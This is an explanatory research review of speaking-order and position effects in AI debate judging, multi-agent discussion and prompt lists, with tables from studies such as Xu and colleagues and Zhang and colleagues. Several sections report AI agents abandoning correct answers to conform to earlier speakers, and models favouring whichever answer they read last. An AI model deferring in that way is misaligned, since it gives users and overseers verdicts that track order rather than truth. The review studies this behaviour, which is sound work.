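Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge all 68 debates to select versions in which the tricks worked. They published the models' verdicts but did not compare them with the human ones. The models were right in 87 of 204 verdicts (43%) when the true side spoke first and in 129 of 204 (63%) when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human result. Overall, the models chose the closing side 60% of the time, whereas people chose the opening side 61% of the time.

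The table shows how often each group chose the opening side. The human figures come from the participants who explained their verdicts.

| Story | Opening side accused | People choosing the opening side | Models choosing the opening side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | Real culprit | 72% | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | Real culprit | 66% | 34% |
| Missing briefcase | Innocent suspect | 71% | 44% |
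| Stolen trophy | Innocent suspect | 49% | 29% |

In every story, the models chose the closing side more often than people did, by 20 to 32 percentage points. Both groups judged the same debates, so a story being hard for everyone can't explain the gap. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that human and AI judges differ than either group's verdicts are that speaking order affects the outcome.

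One weakness of this evidence is that the models helped to select the material, because the researchers kept a version with a trick only if at least one of these models moved towards the side using it and none moved away. The plain debates didn't go through this selection, though, and the models chose the closing side in 15 of those 24 verdicts. A more serious weakness is that people and models may find different arguments convincing. If the closing sides happened to have cases that appeal to models, the same pattern would appear without any effect of order.

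The models also differed in how often they chose the closing side. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in about three quarters of the debates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in nearly two thirds. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in only 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts depended almost entirely on the story. The model chose the same suspect in every version of two stories, and in 15 of 17 versions of each of the others.

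If people do favour the opening side in these debates, the format may be part of the reason. The opening speech was the first account of the case that participants read, and its author had selected facts that suited one side. Pennington and Hastie proposed that jurors build a story from the evidence, and people reading a debate might similarly fit later speeches into that first account. People also read the debate one speech at a time, though they could go back, while the models received the whole text in one prompt. However, Liu and colleagues didn't vary any of these features, and the trial experiments described earlier mostly found either a recency effect or no clear order effect.

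### Extra reply or recency?

If the second debater has an advantage with AI judges, it could come from the extra reply or from the judge favoring what it read last. The pixel game shows that the chance to respond can be enough to create one, because its judge had no information about order. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that an extra reply does little for accuracy in text debates, but they don't show how much it helps the second debater.

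The detective debates hint at a recency effect. The AI that wrote them was told to reply to a fixed outline of the opponent's case, not to the wording of the actual speeches. The second speaker therefore probably gained less from going second than it would in a live debate, yet four of the six models still leaned towards the second speaker. This evidence is weak because there were only four stories and the speaking order was not swapped.

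Simultaneous debates allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can swap the order of the two speeches in each round without making them incoherent. Any consistent preference for the later speech is then recency bias. If second debaters have a larger advantage in sequential debates than in simultaneous ones, with the same models, questions and sides, the difference comes from their extra reply.

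Carro and colleagues had their judge read every simultaneous debate in both orders, which produced 3,480 verdicts. They averaged over the two orders to cancel any position bias, but did not report how often the later speech won.

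## When AI agents answer in turn, does the first or the last prevail?

In many AI systems, several agents work without a judge or fixed sides. They answer the same question in turn, read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote or stop when they agree. As on a committee, the earlier answers can change what a late speaker says in its first turn.

In most experiments where AI agents answer in turn, an agent's view is more likely to prevail if it speaks first. The size of the effect varies a lot between models, because some readily adopt what they have just read and others don't.

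### One strong agent and two weak ones

Xu and colleagues ran the clearest order swap. Each of their teams had two copies of a weaker model and one of a stronger model, such as two copies of GPT-4o mini and one of Gemini 3 Flash. The three agents answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, speaking in the same order each round, and the majority answer in the final round was the verdict. The strong agent spoke before both weak agents in one version and after both in the other. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairings of models on 798 questions from four test sets, covering graduate-level science, algebra and a wide range of academic subjects.

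About 45% of questions counted as disputes, meaning the two models gave different answers when working alone and the debate ended on one of those answers.

| Test set | Strong agent's answer prevailed when it spoke first | When it spoke last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
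| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

The strong agent did better when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of pairing and test set. By the order-swap calculation, the first speaker won about 60% of disputes and the last speaker won about 40%.

On average, the strong agent still won most disputes when it spoke last, although it had one vote against two and needed at least one weak agent to end up on its side. Of the two strong models, Gemini 3 Flash won 87% of disputes when it spoke first and 69% when it spoke last, while Gemini 2.5 Flash won 73% and 48%.

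Order mattered more when the models were closer in ability. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 53% of questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 44%. When the two were paired, Flash won 73% of disputes when it answered first and only 36% when it answered last. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini were further apart, with solo accuracies of 72% and 36%, and Gemini 3 Flash won 92% of disputes when it answered first and 80% when it answered last. Across all the teams, each extra percentage point between the models' solo accuracies was associated with an order effect about 0.4 points smaller. The Flash-Lite team's 36-point order effect is an extreme case, though. Mistral Small was about as close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in accuracy, but the order effect in that team was 22 points.

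Accuracy changed much less than influence. The strong agent's win rate rose by 21 points on 45% of the questions, which moved the verdict to its answer on roughly nine questions in every hundred, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. The strong agent must have been wrong on many of those nine questions, either because the weak agents were right or because neither side was.

Both orders also beat the strong model working alone, which scored 62.3%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the weak agents help. That may be right, but the strong agent had four chances to answer in the debate and only one when working alone, so some of the gain could come from reconsidering its answer.

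### How the last agent's answer disappears

Xu and colleagues give an example of a model that answered a question correctly alone but incorrectly in a debate. The question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the piece of metal that locks a gear to a shaft. Alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly chose the diameter of the shaft, while Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, two copies of Flash-Lite spoke first and both chose thickness. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose thickness as well, without mentioning the diameter. All three agents kept that answer for the remaining rounds.

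The strong agent spoke last in every round, but by then it had nothing different to say. The same sometimes happened to Ben in the earlier drug-approval example. One transcript can't show how often this happens, and Xu and colleagues picked this one partly to show that telling an agent to be less agreeable could preserve the right answer.

Agents can find it hard to abandon a wrong answer that most of their team shares. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had teams of agents solve logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started a round of debate as part of a wrong majority, it ended the round with the right answer 34% of the time. Flash-Lite did so less than 4% of the time in one of its teams.

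Wu and colleagues also report that "debate order" had no significant effect on accuracy, but they were varying the order of topics. The agents discussed one puzzle character at a time, following either a fixed sequence or one they had agreed on. The estimated difference in accuracy was 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.7. This result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' because it isn't evidence about which agent should speak first.

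A better reason for caution about the 21-point effect is that Xu and colleagues tested only two of the possible orders, and the two weak agents spoke one after the other in both. When the strong agent spoke last, it read two answers that probably agreed, since they came from copies of one model and the second copy had read the first copy's answer. When the strong agent spoke first, the next agent read only one answer. The strong agent may therefore have yielded to a majority, and might have held out against a single earlier speaker. Putting it in the middle would have helped show whether it yields only to a majority or to any earlier speaker.

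The influence measure is also limited because it records only whether the verdict matches an answer that one side gave alone, not how the team reached it. If the weak agents reconsider and find the right answer themselves, the verdict still counts as a win for the strong agent. This could inflate the strong agent's win rate in both orders, but it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. The measure requires discrete answers that can be compared, so it is of little use for tasks such as writing or planning, where a verdict can combine parts of several views.

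### Two agents and a moral dilemma

When only two agents debate, neither has a majority to yield to. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran thousands of these debates for *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They took 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models had to blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or say they needed more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

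Each pair of models debated both simultaneously (parallel) and in turn (round-robin). The results for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed sharply.

| Protocol | Debates that ended in agreement in round one |
|---|---|
| Parallel | 66% |
| Claude first, then GPT-4.1 | Nearly 90% |
| GPT-4.1 first, then Claude | 40% |

The parallel figure measures how often the two models agree without influencing each other. When Claude opened, agreement was about 24 percentage points above that baseline. Claude's opening verdict was independent in both protocols, so the extra agreement must come mostly from GPT-4.1 immediately adopting Claude's verdict when it wouldn't have reached it alone.

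When GPT-4.1 opened, agreement fell below the baseline of about 66%, where it should have stayed if Claude had ignored what it read. Claude may have tended to disagree with what it read, or the different instructions in the two protocols may have changed its verdicts. Either way, GPT-4.1 got no early advantage from speaking first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen report how often these debates reached agreement and how often each model changed its verdict, but not how often the first speaker's original verdict won.

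Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved like GPT-4.1. When it answered after either of the other two models, the debate ended in round one about 90% of the time, compared with 53% or 54% when the two answered in parallel.

### Measuring inertia and conformity

When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict readily. This was surprising because in parallel debates it had changed its verdict least often of the three models, in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. In those same debates, Claude changed its verdict in 28% of dilemmas and Gemini in 41%.

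To explain this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that gives every possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ(v) + φ(v) + α · S(v) + β · P(v) + γ · W(v).

The first term, θ(v), is the agent's general preference for verdict v, and φ(v) is how well the verdict suits the dilemma. S(v) is 1 if the agent itself gave v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. P(v) counts how often v has come up in previous rounds, so β measures conformity to those earlier verdicts. W(v) counts how many agents have already given v in the current round, so γ measures conformity to them. A higher score makes a verdict more likely. Each agent has its own α, β and γ.

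Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives its odds ratio. An odds ratio of 9.20 for γ means that when one earlier speaker in the same round gives a verdict, the agent's odds of giving the same verdict are 9.20 times as high. The last column below applies this to a verdict that the agent would otherwise give 20% of the time.

| Model | Inertia (odds ratio) | Conformity within the round (odds ratio) | Chance of the 20% verdict after one earlier speaker gives it |
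|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.9 | 0.50 | 11% |

Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in additional debates and found that reading a verdict in the current round roughly halved the model's odds of giving the same one (coefficient −0.698). A first speaker followed by DeepSeek would therefore get less immediate agreement than chance alone would produce.

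These estimates explain why GPT-4.1 behaves differently in parallel and sequential debates. In a parallel debate, it gives a verdict before reading anything and then sticks to it, because its inertia is much stronger than its conformity to previous rounds (odds ratio 1.30). When it speaks second in a sequential debate, it reads its opponent's verdict before giving its first, so there is no inertia yet to counteract conformity. The people in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment were likewise harder to influence once they had given their own judgment.

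The within-round odds ratios depend on the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed for differences between individual debates, the ratios fell to about 6.2 for GPT-4.1, 3.7 for Gemini and 0.8 for Claude, but the ranking of the three models stayed the same. They ran each debate only once, so the result for a single dilemma might differ on another run, although the averages over 1,000 dilemmas should be fairly stable.

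#### Three agents in six orders

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran debates among all three models, in all six speaking orders. Nearly every debate reached agreement, and those that Claude opened ended in the first round almost 90% of the time, whichever model spoke next.

The position of Claude, the least conforming model, affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, over 70% of debates ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 favours most, that the other person was to blame. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A cascade needs the second speaker to go along with the first, and Claude mostly didn't. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. A designer therefore needs to know which agent speaks just before another, as well as whether an agent speaks early or late.

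### Arguing until one side gives in

The agents in these moral debates were told to look for the right verdict. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) instead gave two agents opposing positions on a contested topic, such as whether museums should be free, and told each to convince the other. The debate continued until one agent accepted the other's position. The study was mainly about abusive language, so in many debates one agent was told to be rude, but the researchers also recorded which agent spoke first.

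| Model | Starter's win rate when arguing for the motion | When arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral 24B | 58% | 62% |

Over nearly 8,700 debates, the side that spoke first won more than half the time with every model, whether it argued for or against the motion. A general preference for one side therefore can't explain the result. This also makes the result easier to interpret than that of the detective-story debates, where the order never changed within a story.

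Part of the advantage could come from the rules. The starter has nothing to concede to on its first turn, so the second speaker gets the first opportunity to give in. If each agent had the same small chance of conceding on every turn after that, and debates lasted nine turns on average, about as long as the polite ones did with Llama, the starter would win 53% of the time, well short of 68%. This calculation is only a rough guide because the real debates varied less in length than a constant chance of conceding would imply.

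Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest two other causes. The opening argument may anchor the reply, or training may have made the models too willing to agree with whatever they read. The experiment doesn't test either. The win rates also pool polite and abusive debates. Abusive agents won 60% to 75% of the time, so if they started more often than polite ones, that could explain some of the starter's advantage. But Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold report that the advantage appeared regardless of the level of abuse.

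### Ten rounds of politics

Early influence doesn't always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) staged debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of discussion and closing statements. After every contribution, another model scored each agent's agreement with a statement on the topic from 1 to 7.

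The researchers tried all six speaking orders of the Republican, Democrat and neutral agents. Order had a statistically significant effect on the average scores in debates about abortion, climate change and gun violence, three of the four topics. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing statements, the agents' attitudes were much the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

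Announcing the closing statement may have erased some of the first speaker's early influence that would otherwise have survived the ten rounds of argument. When Bandaru and colleagues compared debates that announced the closing statement with debates that simply continued, they found that the announcement itself changed the agents' positions. The neutral agent moved back somewhat further towards its initial attitude, and the Republican moved sharply towards the Democrat.

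The agents also had political identities to maintain and no verdict to agree on. In Xu and colleagues' debates, an agent could drop its answer completely in the first round, leaving nobody to argue for it. More discussion can't bring that answer back unless an agent works it out again. In their pilot runs, agreement rose quickly in the first few rounds and had mostly levelled off by the fourth.

Bandaru and colleagues settled on a single order for their main experiments, with the neutral agent first. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) instead draws a new random speaking order for every round. This stops any one agent from always going first, but it averages out the order effect instead of measuring it.

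### Do reasoning models behave differently?

Most of the models in these debates are now old, and many answer without working through the problem first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their results may not carry over to newer models that reason. The evidence on reasoning models is less direct, because it comes from experiments that did not measure the effect of swapping the speaking order.

In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models debated 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The models were Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each with 32 billion parameters. One model, chosen at random, answered first. The second read that answer, looked for flaws and gave its own. If they disagreed, the first model could defend its answer or concede. If it defended it, the second model had the final turn.

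The hardest questions were counterfactuals, such as whether a student would have scored lower without drinking coffee. The models disagreed on about a quarter of these, and in most of those disputes the first model ended up accepting the second model's answer. At first sight, this result clearly favors the later speaker.

But the count leaves out every case in which the second model would have disagreed on its own but went along with the opener after reading its answer, because those cases look like immediate agreement. On counterfactual questions, Qwen3's initial answers were right 72% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 68%. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 42% of the questions, but they disagreed on only a quarter. The models may make the same mistakes, since both come from the Qwen family, or the second model may have deferred in some cases. The design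 can't distinguish between these explanations, because the second model never answered the same question without seeing the opener's answer. The opener was also the first to be asked to reconsider, which gave the second model the advantage that the starter had in Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debates.

Vamosi and Forkert suspect a pull towards the first answer. After debate, accuracy was 89.4% for Qwen3 and 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The models still disagreed on only 148 questions, so the gap presumably reflects which of them opened. The two figures should be almost equal if the opener's answer made no difference. The gap was largest, at 4.5 percentage points, on questions about the effects of an action, and almost zero on counterfactuals. This fits a modest first-speaker advantage on some questions, but the two models also had different tasks. The opener had to set out a full causal analysis,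 while the second model only had to criticise it.

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues included newer reasoning models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. When agents could see earlier recommendations, the choices of non-reasoning models moved 2.4 times as far from independent judgment as those of reasoning models. When the list was ordered by popularity, the ratio was 3.2, and GPT-5 came close to the human benchmark. Every model still showed some herding.

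Early mistakes also tended to persist among the models. In the experiment with people, later choices moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models showed no such consistent correction. When songs were listed by popularity, the models' average change was close to zero. An agent that could read the others' reasons as well as their counts might have found a mistake in those reasons, or a better argument for following the crowd.

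## When views are listed in a prompt, does the last one count most?

When agents answer in turn, later agents read earlier answers before giving their own. Many systems avoid this by having each agent answer alone. A program then pastes the answers into one prompt, and either a model reads them and decides, or the agents read them and revise their own. One answer still has to come last in the prompt, even though the agents didn't take turns.

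In the main experiment on such lists, several small models strongly favored the answers placed last, whether those answers were right or wrong. Some stronger models did this much less, and in other tasks the first text counts most, so this isn't a general rule.

### Putting the right answers last

Qian Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment for *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. Ten copies of a model each answered a question alone, reasoning step by step. Each copy then received the others' answers in one prompt, under near-identical headings, and gave an updated answer. The questions covered logical deduction (working out the order of several objects from clues), geometric shapes and mathematics.

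The researchers compared ordinary lists with "Truth Last" lists, in which they used the answer key to put the agents with right answers at the end. The table shows the accuracy of six of the nine models with Truth Last lists, with the gain over ordinary lists in brackets.

| Model | Logic | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% (+22.8) | 48.0% (+22.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% (+11.4) | 76.0% (+11.2) |
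| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.6% (+13.6) | 89.6% (+24.4) |
| qwen-turbo | 91.6% (+9.2) | 64.8% (+6.4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.4% (+3.2) | 76.0% (+4.0) |
| qwen-plus | 94.0% (0) | 69.6% (+4.4) |

The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 6.6 points or less.

The models differ partly because some had less room to improve. On logic, qwen-plus was already right 94% of the time with an ordinary list. But this doesn't explain the results on geometry, where qwen-plus and the DeepSeek model both started at 65.2%, yet qwen-plus gained 4.4 points and the DeepSeek model gained 24.4. Perhaps qwen-plus is less sensitive to position. Or its ten copies may have mostly given the same answer, so that reordering the answers would change little. A plain majority vote over independent answers would fit this second explanation, since it raised the DeepSeek model's geometry score from 62.4% to 74.0% but raised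 that of qwen-plus only from 52.4% to 54.8%.

Truth Last measures how much position matters, but nobody could use it in practice, because sorting the answers by correctness requires already knowing the right one. The paper's practical substitute, MADC, puts last the answer that agrees most with the others. Accuracy was lower when the right answers came first. One sentence in the paper attributes the significant improvement to "Truth First", but this looks like a slip, because the surrounding discussion and the conclusions favour Truth Last.

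The agents' revised answers also agreed more when the list put the right answers last than when it was in ordinary order. The 3B model's geometry answers agreed more even when the right answers came *first*, though accuracy didn't improve. Agreement after reading a list is therefore poor evidence that the agents are right.

A designer could come closer to Truth Last by ordering the answers according to each model's record on past questions. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) tested this with five models and a summarizer, another model that combines their answers into one. In the example it reports, the summarizer did better when the answers ran from the least accurate model to the most accurate than in the reverse order. Telling the summarizer how accurate each model was helped on two test sets and hurt on a third, so ordering the answers can't simply replace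 stating each model's accuracy.

### Forty right answers against forty wrong ones

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many late answers it takes to overturn a verdict. They picked three logic questions about the ages of vehicles, the prices of fruit and the order of books on a shelf. For each question, they ran Qwen2.5-7B 400 times and kept 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones, along with their reasoning. They then built lists that began with all 40 answers of one kind and added answers of the other kind one at a time.

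The table shows how often the model gave the right answer after reading each list.

| Question | First 40 answers | No opposing answers | 10 added at the end | 20 added | 40 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Right | 100% | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Vehicles | Wrong | 0% | 62% | 78% | 94% |
| Fruit | Right | 100% | 52% | 32% | 4% |
| Fruit | Wrong | 0% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Books | Right | 98% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
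| Books | Wrong | 2% | 52% | 68% | 78% |

When the prompt listed 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones in separate blocks, the model's verdict matched the last block in 94% of runs. Even when only ten right answers followed 40 wrong ones, the model was right in more than half of runs on each of the three questions.

According to the paper's summary, 20 late agents can produce a "50% change" against a base of 40, but its detailed figures show a stronger effect for this model. Accuracy first fell below half after 7 to 12 late wrong answers. When the order was reversed, it first rose above half after 6 to 8 late right answers. The smaller 3B model followed the same pattern less clearly. With 40 answers on each side, it was right 0% to 18% of the time when the wrong answers came last and 68% to 78% of the time when the right answers did.

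In a third version, right and wrong answers alternated, starting with a right one. On the vehicles question, the 7B model was right 6% of the time after one right answer and one wrong one. Adding a right answer raised this to 94%, adding another wrong one lowered it to 4%, and adding another right one raised it to 92%. Zhang and colleagues take these swings as a sign that alternating answers works badly, but the swings also match whichever answer came last. Lists of odd length contain one more right answer than wrong, which may explain some of the high scores. Lists of even length contain equal numbers of each, and on this question the model usually gave the wrong answer that came last when those lists were short. With 80 answers, the alternating lists gave 56%, 44% and 14% accuracy on the three questions, so the last answer alone no longer determined the result.

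These results are among the clearest on position, but they cover only three questions and two small models from one family. The researchers chose questions on which the 7B model gave many right and many wrong answers, so it was unsure to begin with, and position probably matters most in such cases. Each percentage comes from 50 runs and has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is too small to change the main finding but makes the exact tipping points uncertain.

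### When the first text counts more, or position hardly matters

In an early test of answer order in AI debates, *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had two copies of LLaMA 2 70B debate, and varied whether a copy read its own earlier answer before or after the other's. The order made a negligible difference when the two copies ran at similar temperatures (a setting for how random a model's output is), but it could make a significant difference when the temperatures were far apart. Copies at similar temperatures probably gave similar answers, so the order in which they were read mattered little.

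In summaries of news articles, the first view has had the most influence instead. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, in all six orders. The model had to write a neutral overview that represented all three sides fairly. The overviews scored as closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and the second and third places didn't differ. Position accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and it had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual support. The first article may have set the frame of the overview, but the task didn't require a verdict.

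Position may hardly matter when a prompt lists hundreds of short texts. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarize 500 or 1,000 public comments, and found no consistent relation between a comment's place in the list and how well the summary represented it.

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) offers a closer parallel to two disagreeing critics. Fitch gave the small model Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different things, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" as ways to run a project. Simply swapping the documents would not have separated the model's tendency to favor particular words from its response to the sources, so Fitch ran each of the 13 word pairs in four versions, varying both which document came first and which word each one recommended.

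The first document had an advantage in all ten wordings of the prompt, but the size of that advantage varied fivefold. If the choice were otherwise even, the smallest advantage would lead the model to choose the first document 54% of the time, and the largest 71%. The advantage was largest when the two documents were identical except for the recommendation. When the documents carried labels such as "official guideline" and "team update", the labels had about four times as much effect as position. Measuring primacy with a single prompt therefore gives little information about the model in general, as Fitch also stresses.

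The same model can favour the first option or the last, depending on how it has to answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that gpt-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by about 16 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words, but towards the last-listed option by up to 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. Most of the other models tested showed little order effect. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models from the Llama and Qwen families relied more on whichever claim appeared immediately before the question, whether it came from the user or a document.

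These findings make it less surprising that Zhang and colleagues saw the largest effects in small models, several of them from the Qwen family. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), Qwen2.5-3B chose the first of two options 21% of the time, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B were each within two percentage points of 50%. GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time, so the weaker models didn't all lean the same way.

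Current models are steadier, but the order of the material still affects their answers. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same material in six orders and counted how often the answer changed at least once. When they shuffled whole documents, the answer changed on 8% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26% for ChatGPT 5.5. Some of these changes would have occurred without any reordering. The researchers repeated runs in a single order only with two Gemini models, and the results indicated that order accounted for a substantial share of the changes in those models. The audit didn't measure the direction of the changes, so it can't show whether they favored the first or the last document.

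### How a model's design can favour the start or the end

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each of many layers, a step called attention updates every token with information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. The models discussed here use a causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. Information from the first token can therefore reach every later token, while information from the last token can't reach any earlier one.

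*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this asymmetry builds up from layer to layer. In a three-word text where each word divides its attention equally between itself and the words before it, the third word's representation is an equal mix of all three after one layer. In the second layer it again draws equally on all three, but the second word is now half made up of the first, so the first word reaches the third both directly and through the second. After three layers, 79% of the third word's representation comes from the first word and only 4% from the third word itself. With enough such layers, nearly all of it would come from the first word.

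Real models don't behave like this, partly because residual connections add each layer's result to what the token already held instead of overwriting it. If a quarter of each new state comes from attention and three quarters from the old state, 58% of the third word's state still comes from that word after three layers, as the last row of the table shows.

| Three-word example | First word | Second word | Third word |
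|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three layers, attention only | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Three layers, with residual connections | 24% | 18% | 58% |

The last row is U-shaped, with the middle word contributing least. Researchers have seen a similar pattern in long prompts, where models use information in the middle less well than information at either end. They call it "lost in the middle".

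Position encodings, which give the model information about where tokens stand, can also favour the end. One type subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to distance. For this type, Wu and colleagues calculate that the token with the most influence lies about

t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens back, where t is the number of layers and m is the penalty per token. With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1, that is about 300 tokens back. A penalty of 0.5 brings it to about 50, and doubling the number of layers doubles the distance. Depth pulls influence towards the start of the text, and the encoding pulls it towards the end. Many current models use another type of encoding, which rotates the numbers that represent each token and usually has a weaker pull towards the end.

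The calculations by Wu and colleagues leave out residual connections. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added them in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, using the strength they measured in each layer of ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared the predictions with how sensitive each model's next word was to every earlier token. The attention-only theory misplaced influence by an average of 62% of the length of the text. Including residual connections cut the error to 9%, and the predicted and measured curves were often U-shaped.

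This theory makes both primacy and recency plausible, but it doesn't predict which view in a list will have the most influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured influence on the next word in ordinary web text and left the link to task performance for future work. Position effects also depend on the training data. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks on data in which the useful item was equally likely to be anywhere, the lost-in-the-middle pattern didn't appear. It appeared in networks with position encodings when the useful item in the training data was always first or last. Two models with the same design could therefore treat the same list differently because they were trained on different text. Models may also have learned that later statements often correct earlier ones, which would favour the end of a list independently of the causal mask.

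Reasoning before answering can reduce some effects of order. A model can't use a passage while processing a question that comes before it. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), Gemini scored 11.8 points higher when the passage came before the question and answer options than when it came after them. The gap shrank to 2.0 points when the model reasoned step by step, presumably because the reasoning comes after both. But this doesn't protect every model against position effects in a list of views. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also reasoned step by step, and the largest single gain from Truth Last was for a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

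### Why the first speaker can win when the last text counts most

The first speaker did better in Xu and colleagues' debates, which seems odd if models give extra weight to the end of a list. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments changed different things. Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote their answers before reading anyone else's, so moving an answer to the end didn't change its content. In Xu and colleagues' debates, late speakers had already read the early ones, so an agent may no longer hold its original view by the time it speaks in the favoured position.

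Both results can hold at once, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two agents disagree, and an outside model reads both statements and picks one. Let c be the chance that the second agent adopts the first agent's view before writing, and r the chance that the outside model picks the later of two conflicting statements. The second agent's original view wins only if the agent keeps it and the outside model picks it, which has probability (1 − c) × r.

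| Chance that the second agent gives way (c) | Its view wins if r = 50% | If r = 65% | If r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% | 52% | 72% |
| 40% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| 60% | 20% | 26% | 36% |

The top row describes independent answers in a list, where recency is the only effect. In lower rows, the first speaker gains and eventually overtakes the last. With r at 65%, the last speaker loses its advantage once it gives way more than 23% of the time. In the forty-against-forty test, the verdict followed the last block 94% of the time. Even with r that high, giving way 47% of the time would cancel the advantage.

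A single tendency could produce both patterns. A model that gives extra weight to what it has just read will favour the last answer in a list. If the same model speaks second in a debate, it will have just read the first speaker's answer when it gives its own, so the tendency would help the first speaker.

This account also covers several of the other AI experiments.

| Setting | Can the later side change its view before it first speaks? | View that tended to win |
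|---|---|---|
| Independent answers in a list, mostly with small models | No | Last |
| AI debaters with fixed sides and an AI judge | No | Last, on weaker evidence |
| Agents answering in turn | Yes | First, for most models |
| Agents arguing until one gives in | Yes | First |
| Independent articles or short documents | No | First, by varying margins |

The top row of the calculation roughly describes debaters with fixed sides, except that the second debater also gets to reply. Agents that answer in turn belong in a lower row, and which one depends on how readily each model conforms to the previous speaker.

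The last row of the table fits this account less well. Nobody had influenced the writing of Ma's news articles or Fitch's documents, yet the first text had the advantage, so r in the calculation was below 50%. In a debate, such a reader would add to the first speaker's advantage. The account explains why turn-taking can favour the first speaker whatever the reader prefers, but someone still has to measure r for the particular model and prompt.

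It also remains untested, because the two main experiments differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models and ran four rounds, while Zhang and colleagues used ten copies of one model and usually a single round of revision. In both, the agents themselves decided the outcome, so the calculation simplifies by assuming an outside reader. GPT-4o mini, which took part in both experiments, gained only 3 or 4 points from Truth Last. Conformity could easily outweigh a recency effect of that size.

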